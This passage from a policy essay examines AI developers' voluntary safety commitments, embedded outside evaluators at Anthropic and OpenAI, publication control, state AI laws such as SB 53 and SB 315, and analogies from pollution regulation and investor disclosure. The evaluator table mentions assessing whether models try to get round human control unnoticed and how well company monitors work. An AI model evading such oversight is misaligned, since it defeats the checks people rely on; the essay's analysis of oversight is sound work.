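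Anthropic revised its pause pledge in the same month as the confrontation. It gave up that well-known commitment because keeping it might have let rivals overtake it, but it kept another and lost a powerful customer as a result. Regulators and customers would do better to ask which promise they are relying on, and what could make it too hard to keep, than to make a single judgement of whether Anthropic keeps its word.

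### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, an arrangement they call embedded evaluation. Amodei pledged first, and Altman soon followed with an offer of "employee-like access". In the White House accord, six companies also made a more general promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. If companies kept these promises in full, outsiders could check much of what they now have to take on trust, including whether a pause is real.

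Anthropic quickly named an evaluator. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would lead the work. Embedded evaluators would be able to watch training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, but many details were still undecided. McCandlish said that METR's November assessment wasn't part of this programme and had begun well before it.

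The choice of Accenture raises a question of independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture published something Anthropic disliked, it could lose that joint business as well as the evaluation contract. TRUSTe's fees gave it a similar reason to be lenient. But a large firm would be hurt less by losing one client than a small non-profit whose reputation depends on access to a few laboratories.

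OpenAI took longer to choose, but its arrangements are more specific. In November it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with four organisations. The details in the table come mainly from the assessors' announcements and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that quotes the agreements at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time inside OpenAI | Notable limit |
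|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to get round human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
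| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks from early December | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These agreements don't yet fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal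 messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027. Altman's pledge had no deadline, so the agreements could be a first step toward keeping it or a quiet substitute for it. Thezvi suspects a retreat, partly because OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

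None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, a gap that thezvi also points out. They cover how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitors work. These subjects may be more urgent, but the assessments don't show customers whether the company keeps its written promises. Compliance reviews might also be easier to do well, because checking whether a company ran a promised test is much simpler than predicting from tests how a model will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that such predictions are difficult.

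### Who controls the findings

Evaluators with good access can still be of little use to regulators and customers if the company decides what they publish. Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

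Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's published principles also give it time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but if a finding is embarrassing and endangers no one, it mainly gives the company time to prepare an answer.

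Limits on the right to redact are hard to enforce, because the evidence that best shows how dangerous a model is may also show how to build it. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will give its complete findings, including any the public can't see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is above the company's management.

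An evaluator may also hold back without any redaction. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Reuters reports that they first had two days on site, extended to six after they found gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else of importance. But they acknowledged that while drafting and editing they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. They worried because the arrangement was voluntary, and a company that dislikes a harsh report can choose not to invite evaluators again. A law such as Illinois' SB 315 at least obliges the company to hire one.

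Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving the assessors' staff and for setting different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm much of the article's account. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to approve staff, since any company would want to screen people who could copy its most valuable technology. But rejecting someone for being too critical would be a problem, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from a rejection on security grounds.

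Employees' willingness to talk matters as much as the written terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, colleagues who heard about the dismissals may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything the company hasn't approved. In Apollo's pilot, assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved, so employees will know that the company hears about these conversations.

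Transluce, which is taking no payment from OpenAI, plans to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers would then know about a refusal even if the information OpenAI withheld stayed secret. If the other assessors did the same, readers could check whether OpenAI treated potentially embarrassing requests differently from others.

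## How regulators and legislators respond to developers' own frameworks

Outside evaluators see only what an AI developer agrees to show them, but a regulator can often demand documents and punish a refusal. If it rarely uses those powers, that is a rough sign that it trusts the developer. Legislators decide whether the regulator gets those powers. A voluntary framework might lead to lighter oversight by the regulator, give legislators a text to build a law on, or convince them that they don't need a law.

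### Companies that report their own violations

The best evidence on lighter oversight comes from pollution control. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations. One part of the fine takes back what the company gained by breaking the rules, for example by putting off buying a filter. The other part, called the gravity component, is the punishment.

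*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes when the EPA reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. The EPA waives the whole gravity component, the part of a penalty based on the violation's seriousness, if a company finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 21 days without prompting, corrects it within 60 days, acts to prevent a repeat and cooperates throughout. A company that finds the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions pays a quarter of that component. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

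Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations and towards others. The companies that had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then complied better and improved their environmental performance, so Toffel and Short conclude that they deserved the lighter enforcement.

Companies that were already improving may have been more likely to self-report, in which case the commitment changed little. This possibility matters more for designing a disclosure policy than for deciding which plants to inspect. If 10% of self-reporting plants and 30% of other plants are breaking the rules, moving 50 inspections from the first group to the second should uncover 15 violations instead of 5, whatever the reason for the difference.

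Lighter oversight makes sense only for companies that really do perform better. In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Toffel and Short found that self-policing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators watched them less. They found strong evidence of both effects among facilities with clean records but none among those with a history of problems, whose promises inspectors apparently didn't simply trust.

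In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), the same researchers, Short and Toffel, studied when companies follow through on a commitment to police themselves. They looked at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were again less likely to follow through.

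The two studies are in tension. Good conduct justifies fewer inspections, but inspections help keep conduct good. If a regulator stopped inspecting companies with clean records, those records might no longer be good evidence of their conduct a few years later. Users faced the same problem in the models that treat trust as reduced checking, and those who did best kept checking occasionally.

Regulators also need to know which violations companies choose to disclose. *Big field, small potatoes* compares violations disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they involved missing or late reports more often and emissions less often.

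The structure of the fine may explain some of this. A company that files a report late might gain $5,000 and face a gravity component of $50,000. It pays $5,000 if it confesses and $55,000 if it stays silent and is caught, so confessing is cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds about 9%. A company that saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, with a gravity component of $100,000, still pays $200,000 if it confesses, so staying silent is cheaper unless the chance of discovery exceeds two-thirds. The policy also excludes seriously harmful violations, which similarly discourages companies from confessing them. The number of confessions is therefore a poor measure of candour, but the pattern doesn't prove that companies used small confessions to distract inspectors from larger offences.

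Companies seem to have earned relief for pledges to reduce pollution as well as for confessions. In 1991 the EPA's 33/50 programme invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and later by half. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) found that participants received fewer inspections.

A clean record is the hardest condition for AI developers to meet, because regulators of frontier AI have only a short history to work from, much of it written by the developers. A factory inspector, by contrast, can look up years of emissions and past violations before deciding whether to believe a company.

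### What the European Commission offers signatories

The European Union explicitly offers lighter oversight as a reason to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said its oversight of providers that sign and follow the code would focus on whether they keep to it. It expects other providers to show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with those in the code. It also warned that these providers might receive more requests for information and access to their models, because its AI Office would know less about how they were complying.

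| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | The same | The same |
| How it can show compliance | By following the code | By explaining measures of its own |
| What the Commission said to expect | Monitoring focused on the code | Possibly more requests for information and access |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
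| Setting the fine | The Commission must take commitments under the code into account | The provider has no such commitments to offer |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

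Signing carried little risk during the first year. The Commission said it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and it could not fine any provider of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers, demand documents, evaluate models and, if necessary, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

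Companies that don't sign are therefore still bound by the law, which is the main difference from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but they lose an easier way of proving compliance. Signatories give the Commission a detailed list of promises to judge them by. A careless company that signs to get lighter treatment takes a bigger risk now that breaking the underlying duties can lead to a fine.

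Meta's refusal of the code is harder to interpret than the refusals in Andreoni's experiment, where sellers who declined to offer a guarantee returned almost nothing. A careful company might reject the code because its lawyers think some clause goes too far. It might also prefer answering extra questions to accepting someone else's list of safety measures.

The pollution studies suggest that the Commission should treat a signature as provisional. The American regulators that Toffel and Short studied reduced scrutiny of companies that had admitted to specific violations and had good records. A company can sign a code without admitting anything, so a signature reveals less than a confession. The Commission could come closer to those conditions by reducing its requests only after a signatory had promptly reported a serious problem or passed an unannounced check.

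### How SB 53 makes a company's own promise enforceable

Later laws also took much of their structure from voluntary frameworks. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and companies at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds and planned responses. The EU code and California's SB 53, both from 2025, require similar documents. This order is consistent with legislators borrowing from companies, but companies also wrote their frameworks with future laws in mind, and the same small group of experts advised both.

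SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers' promises enforceable. Each large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers, among other subjects, how it assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects its model weights and governs itself internally. A developer that fails to comply with its framework violates the act and faces a penalty that depends on the severity of the violation.

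If a developer's framework promised that outside biologists would test every new model before release, and the developer skipped the test once because the biologists were unavailable, California's attorney general would have a case against it. The attorney general wouldn't need to show that the model had harmed anyone. California has no general rule that biologists must test AI models, so a competitor whose framework never mentioned biologists could lawfully do without them.

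The case would be much harder to prove if the framework had promised to consult biologists "where appropriate". SB 53 therefore gives a developer's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises. A well-meaning developer that makes 20 firm promises, and has a 5% chance of accidentally missing each one, should expect one violation on average. It can reduce that number to zero by making no definite promises.

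Several other provisions limit this temptation. The developer must say something on every listed subject, so it can't leave out cybersecurity, for example. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act's ban on misleading statements also covers what the developer says about its own compliance. A company could still weaken its framework every year without breaking the law, but customers and officials would be able to see that it had.

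A developer can also put its boldest promises in a separate document, because the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow need not be its best-known policy. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the framework, but a sincere promise that a company later withdraws isn't necessarily false.

Enforcement depends on the attorney general discovering a breach. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

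SB 53 also protects certain safety employees from retaliation if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the authority to deal with it. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, so the protection might not cover a researcher who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator working inside the company. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said they had been in contact with evaluators.

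### What Illinois' auditors can add

Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028, which would help uncover failures to follow a framework. In the biologists' case, an auditor could compare the framework with the test records and notice that a record was missing, without waiting for an incident or a whistleblower.

Fines deter more when violations are more likely to be discovered, but they may still be too small. If a developer with yearly revenue of $500 million, or about $42 million a month, loses 5% of a month's revenue by waiting a month for the biologists, the delay costs it $2.1 million. That is more than the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, so waiting costs more even if discovery is certain. Illinois' maximum of $3 million for later violations would be enough to deter this developer if an auditor were almost sure to notice, but it would not deter a developer ten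 times as large.

Fines of this size therefore probably work mainly by making a breach official. An insurer or a hospital could then ask the developer about it, and other regulators could use it as a reason to investigate. If auditors' detailed findings stayed confidential, much of that pressure would depend on the state taking action and explaining why.

Illinois' audit requirement also revives one that California considered and dropped. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. The governor vetoed the bill that September and signed SB 53 a year later. The new act centres on companies' own frameworks, so those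 frameworks may have affected the law's strictness more than its timing. But industry lobbying and the governor's other objections to SB 1047 could equally explain why the new act was weaker.

### Experiments on pre-emption

Companies may use voluntary commitments to weaken or delay binding rules, a tactic called pre-emption by self-regulation. Legislators who read a company's framework may conclude that the problem is under control. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this tactic works on people who might demand environmental rules. They ran experiments with voters, government officials, and activists they reached with help from the conservation group Audubon.

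The researchers examined how learning about companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected participants' demand for regulation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups of participants less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. When some stay out, people presumably remember that a voluntary scheme can't reach companies that don't want to join.

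The voters' response is perhaps unsurprising, since few of them follow environmental policy closely. The responses of the activists and officials are more informative, because they had more reason to know the difference between a company's programme and a law. A law usually needs people like them to push for it, so a company can avoid one without persuading the whole public.

A small voluntary commitment can stop a much larger law because legislators judge the law by what it would add to what companies already do. For example, a law that would prevent 40 units of harm and cost 30 to pass and run is worth passing. If companies voluntarily prevent 11 of those units first, the law would prevent only 29 more, which is less than its cost. Legislators then drop it, and 11 units of harm are prevented instead of 40.

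Whether the public loses depends on what makes up the cost of 30. If it is money for inspectors and paperwork, the voluntary programme prevents a little harm without spending that money, and the outcome is about as good as under the law. If it is only the political effort of overcoming the companies' own lobbying, the public is 29 units worse off. The calculation also assumes that companies keep their word, but a company can withdraw its programme once the bill has died, and legislators then have to start again.

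*Private Politics and Public Regulation* models these choices over time. Allowing companies to regulate themselves saves administrative costs but delays regulation, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much damage occurs during the delay. A three-year delay may be tolerable for a slow form of pollution but is more worrying for AI if capabilities change greatly in that time.

Malhotra and his co-authors didn't study AI, and they measured what people said they wanted, not what legislators did. In practice, officials also hear from opponents eager to point out a programme's weaknesses. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra extended the argument to finance with an untested example, suggesting that the circuit breakers stock exchanges use to halt trading might head off a new tax.

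However, other experiments have found that when companies announce a change in practice, support for a law requiring it can increase, depending on people's political views. People may infer from the change that the problem is real, or that the law would be practical. A voluntary framework likewise identifies a danger for legislators and shows them that at least one company considers some precaution affordable.

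### The accord, the investigation and the calls for rules

Events in the United States in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

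The six companies in the accord promised outside audits, the main addition in Illinois' law, though without the law's penalty. A member of Congress who wanted audits might now think a federal law would add little. But Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, weren't among the six. If the pattern in the environmental experiments holds, the incomplete membership should have weakened any effect on the demand for regulation.

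It is even harder to tell whether the accord delayed legislation. It could have removed the urgency if Congress was close to passing a safety law in September, but if Congress was nowhere near agreement, it may have secured promises that the country would otherwise not have had. The effect of the 2023 commitments is similarly unclear. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues, but three years later developers were still asking for national rules. The commitments might have satisfied legislators, or legislators might simply have failed to agree.

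Voluntary commitments also didn't prevent an investigation. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September, one day after companies signed the accord. The inquiry had begun weeks earlier, so it can't have been a response to the accord. A better test of whether the accord earned lighter oversight would be whether the FTC later narrowed the questions it asked the signatories.

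The FTC can act on a broken promise without a special AI law, because it can already pursue companies that deceive their customers, as it did with TRUSTe. A published framework can therefore bring a company more scrutiny, since an investigator can compare a precise promise with internal records and has less to check if the company promised nothing. This is another reason for developers to write vaguely, and a reason for regulators not to treat the absence of a broken promise as evidence of care.

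The accord didn't deter state authorities either. California sued OpenAI in November, less than two months after the company signed it. The suit concerned earlier conduct, and the state had no part in the accord, so a voluntary agreement with one government evidently earns little goodwill from another.

Developers' support for mandatory rules complicates the claim that they use voluntary commitments to avoid regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California passed it, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). A company that only wanted to delay regulation would have little reason to support such rules.

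A careful developer may want a law that binds its rivals, because in the race that Han and colleagues modelled, taking care was ruinous when the other side raced ahead. A large developer may want one because it would burden smaller rivals more. For example, a yearly audit that takes 1% of a large developer's budget might take 10% of a small one's. Innes and Sam note that companies may cut pollution voluntarily for a similar reason, to encourage stricter standards that raise their rivals' costs.

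National rules could also replace state laws. A company subject to the laws of California, New York and Illinois might welcome a single federal law, even one no weaker, because preparing three sets of documents is expensive. The company would welcome the law more if it removed Illinois' audits. In August 2025 OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code or agreed to work with the federal government's AI testing centre. SB 53 as passed lets the state accept certain federal standards in place of its own incident-reporting duties, but developers that sign a voluntary code must still have a framework.

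A general call for regulation commits a company to almost nothing, so legislators can learn more from its position on a particular bill. Its support is most credible when the bill would require something the company doesn't already do, or would punish it for something it has done. Legislators could learn more from OpenAI's call for regulation if the company also supported compulsory checks of its safety framework. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments covers that framework.

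### Speed, expertise and room to revise

Companies can adopt voluntary rules faster than legislatures can pass laws. Anthropic's first policy appeared more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and the EU, which proposed its AI Act in 2021, could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2026. A legislature that waits for agreement may regulate the previous generation of models. But companies can abandon voluntary commitments as quickly as they adopt them. Within two and a half years, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, at about the time the first American law enforcing such frameworks took effect. Early commitments are most useful if a law follows while they are still in place.

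Defenders of voluntary rules also point out that developers know most about their own models. An official who has never trained one could easily require a test that is useless or impossible to run. But developers also know which tests they are likely to fail, and have an interest in leaving those out. SB 53 leaves this risk in place because it lets each company write its own framework. The EU code reduces the risk by giving signatories a common text. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and campaign groups, an approach that lets a government get technical advice without giving companies the final decision.

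Perhaps the best argument against fixing detailed safety rules in a statute is that they would be hard to revise. A threshold that made sense in 2024 could be meaningless two years later, and a legislature might take another two years to correct it. But a company that can revise its own rules to fix a mistake can also weaken them because a rival has overtaken it. SB 53's requirement to publish reasons within 30 days helps a little to distinguish the two, because correcting a mistake is easier to defend than weakening rules to compete. A legislature could go further by making a developer wait for an outside reviewer's opinion before a weaker version took effect.

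### Unwilling companies and penalties

The first argument for mandates is that they cover companies that won't volunteer. Meta refused to sign the EU code but is still bound by the Act, whereas a company that doesn't join the White House accord has no duties under it. The developers least willing to join may also be the least careful, so a voluntary scheme can miss the ones that matter most. In Han and colleagues' simulations, punishing only developers that had pledged produced good results, but the simulations left out harm to the public.

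Mandates also have gaps. SB 53 applies its framework duties only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so a small company that trained a very capable model would have lighter duties. A state also can't easily punish a foreign developer that has no office or assets there and releases its model weights for anyone to download. Lower revenue thresholds would close the first gap but would burden start-ups. Closing the second would require cooperation between governments, and a voluntary agreement may be the only kind they will all accept at first.

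The other main argument for mandates is that they carry penalties, while a company can break a voluntary promise whenever keeping it becomes expensive. Defenders of voluntary rules can reply that an explicit threat may undermine cooperation. Short and Toffel's study of factories offers some support, since those that committed to police themselves without such a threat were more likely to follow through. But the factories also did better when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, which is hard for a regulator without legal powers to do.

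## How investors respond to voluntary and required disclosure

Most investors who distrust a developer can only sell its shares or decline to buy them, whereas a regulator can demand documents. No study seems to have isolated how investors' response to an AI safety commitment depends on whether it is voluntary or required. The closest evidence comes from share prices after companies announced how they use AI, and after governments made companies disclose their carbon emissions or defences against hackers.

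### What a share price can reveal

An event study measures how an announcement changed a company's share price. Researchers estimate how the shares would have moved anyway, usually from how they have followed the market in the past, and subtract this from the actual change:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

If a share that normally moves in line with the market falls 1% over three days while the market falls 0.6%, its abnormal return is −0.4%. A single abnormal return is weak evidence of an announcement's effect, because shares move for many other reasons. Suppose those other reasons give abnormal returns a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Over 500 announcements, the chance variation in the average shrinks to 2/√500, or about 0.09 points, so researchers could detect an average effect of 0.2 points.

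Even a precise estimate of the average share-price reaction is a poor measure of investors' trust in safety promises. Suppose a developer promises to delay dangerous models, and investors expect the delays to cost 3% of the company's value and the avoided accidents to save 1%. The share price falls by 2% if they believe the promise and doesn't move if they think it is empty. But the price also doesn't move if they believe the promise and expect the costs and savings to be equal, or if they had already expected the promise.

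### Announcements about using AI

Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI-related announcements that large European companies made between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, equivalent to a loss of €88 million for a company worth €50 billion. The announcements were about AI in the companies' businesses, not the safety of frontier models, so the negative return may mean only that investors expected the projects to cost more than they would earn.

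Share prices fell less when a company described specific AI technologies or worked with AI specialists. This fits signalling theory, because outsiders can check a specific claim more easily and a named partner can contradict a false one. But companies with better projects may have had more details to give.

Detailed announcements don't always seem to help a company with investors. Across more than 200 AI announcements in the United States by large companies outside the technology industry, the companies' share prices tended to fall. Among those with the strongest technical skills, vague announcements did less damage than highly specific ones. Investors may have wanted these companies to hide their plans from competitors, or seen a detailed AI project as a distraction from the main business. An AI developer could face the same problem if it published detailed safety tests, because a regulator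 might welcome information that an investor would rather keep from rivals.

Keil and colleagues also checked whether investors responded differently when an announcement referred to EU rules such as the AI Act, and found no significant effect. This is the closest these studies come to testing whether it matters if disclosure is voluntary or required. Chatbot users in the study by Yoganathan and colleagues did respond to a notice about the Act, perhaps because it told them something new, whereas professional investors usually know which laws apply to a company. The sample of announcements also ended in 2024, before most of the Act's duties applied.

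Voluntary statements about AI can still be informative. The share of US public companies that mentioned AI in their annual reports rose from 2.36% in 2010 to 20.02% in 2023, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*. Companies that mentioned AI went on to have faster growth in sales and employment, and more volatile share prices. Companies with more AI-skilled employees were also more likely to mention AI, so the statements had some basis in fact.

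Even so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, has warned of "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about a company's AI. Investors who feel misled can sue. Companies could choose whether to discuss AI in these reports, but false claims put them at legal risk.

### From voluntary to compulsory disclosure

In 2013 the UK became the first country to require listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. *Stock market reaction to mandatory carbon disclosure announcements* (Florackis, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and colleagues, 2025) measured abnormal returns around five steps towards the law, focusing on companies that were already reporting emissions voluntarily in 2010, before the law required it.

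Across the five events, the average abnormal return was −0.24%, which wasn't statistically significant. But companies with high emissions for their size and large stakes held by institutions such as pension funds lost about £9 million each on average. The losses were greater if those institutions tended to hold shares for a long time or came from countries with strong norms on climate and sustainability.

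Three things may explain why a disclosure law hurt companies that already disclosed. Voluntary figures varied in quality and were hard to compare, so investors may have expected the law to produce figures that would help them move money to cleaner companies. The law may also have drawn attention to emissions, since the losses were greater when institutional investors were paying more attention on the day. Or investors may have taken it as a sign of stricter climate policy to come. Only the last explanation depends on a government being behind the disclosure. A voluntary scheme with a common format could also make figures comparable, provided that the dirtiest companies joined.

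The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule gives better evidence of what companies write when disclosure is required. They must describe in their annual reports how they manage the risk of cyberattacks and who oversees it. Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* analysed 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024, the first year. Most companies complied, and they added new material instead of moving text from elsewhere in the report.

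Under the rule, companies' descriptions still differed in length, repetition and specificity. These differences were partly related to a company's size, finances, auditor, exposure to lawsuits and what its peers wrote, but not to past cyber incidents or known weaknesses in its computer systems. Investors therefore couldn't take a longer or more detailed description as a sign of better security, or a vague one as a sign of past trouble. A vague description may be prudent, because details could help an attacker.

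Haapamäki and Sihvonen found little response to the descriptions in share prices, in analysts' discussions with companies or in how often people downloaded the reports. Investors may have found the descriptions uninformative. They may also have already known what mattered, because the same rule makes companies report serious incidents promptly. Earlier research shows that share prices typically fall after such incident reports, which suggests that investors pay attention to them.

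Requiring disclosure may also have deprived investors of some information. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite an earlier study in which voluntary cybersecurity disclosures sometimes predicted later breaches. When every company has to disclose, investors can no longer learn from which ones chose to, just as India's spending mandate may have made generous companies harder to recognise. The experts they consulted thought the rule was mainly useful for making companies document their procedures properly, which it can do without affecting investors' trust.

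The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires resemble these annual descriptions because they set out what a developer plans to do. If investors in AI companies behave similarly, incidents will affect share prices more than frameworks do. But under SB 53, developers report incidents to the state, not to shareholders.

### Anthropic's growth after it weakened its pledge

Anthropic's stated revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion in February 2026, when the company weakened its pledge to pause. By May the run rate was over $47 billion, as the software developer Simon Willison noted that month when Anthropic announced its Series H funding round, a private sale of shares. Later accounts make the figure believable. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), third-quarter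 revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.5 billion, or $46 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't show whether customers cared about the pledge, because nobody knows how much the company would have earned if it had kept it. The change could have cut the run rate by a tenth, from $52 billion to the actual $47 billion, without anyone noticing, because the run rate still more than tripled. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense also became public in the same month and may have attracted customers. Other customers had probably never heard of the pledge, or had signed contracts before it changed.

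Revenue also depends heavily on product quality. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, attributes slower growth in the third quarter partly to unpopular Claude models and a strong new competitor from OpenAI. If customers switch for such reasons within a few months, growth in any one quarter is weak evidence of what they think of a safety policy.

Some investors who bought shares after February may have done so partly because of the change, since a company that no longer has to stop while its rivals continue could be worth more.

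An event study couldn't settle the matter, because Anthropic was private in February and had no daily share price. Since its shares began trading on 19 November, researchers can measure how investors react when it revises its policy. But if the company's three-day abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a single revision would have to move the price by about 10%, or $150 billion at the offering value of about $1.5 trillion, to be distinguishable from chance.

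### Safety promises in a share prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, and buyers can sue if it contains a materially false or misleading statement. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and it could list as early as 2027 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

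The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to warn often and promise little. A company has little to lose by warning of an accident that never happens, but if it guarantees that its models are safe and one causes harm, shareholders have grounds to sue. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its disclosure to investors to risks, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks when it listed in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

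Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also told them that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a matter of judgement, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. A serious incident at another developer could hurt Anthropic too, by provoking a public backlash and sweeping regulation, a problem chemical companies also had after Bhopal.

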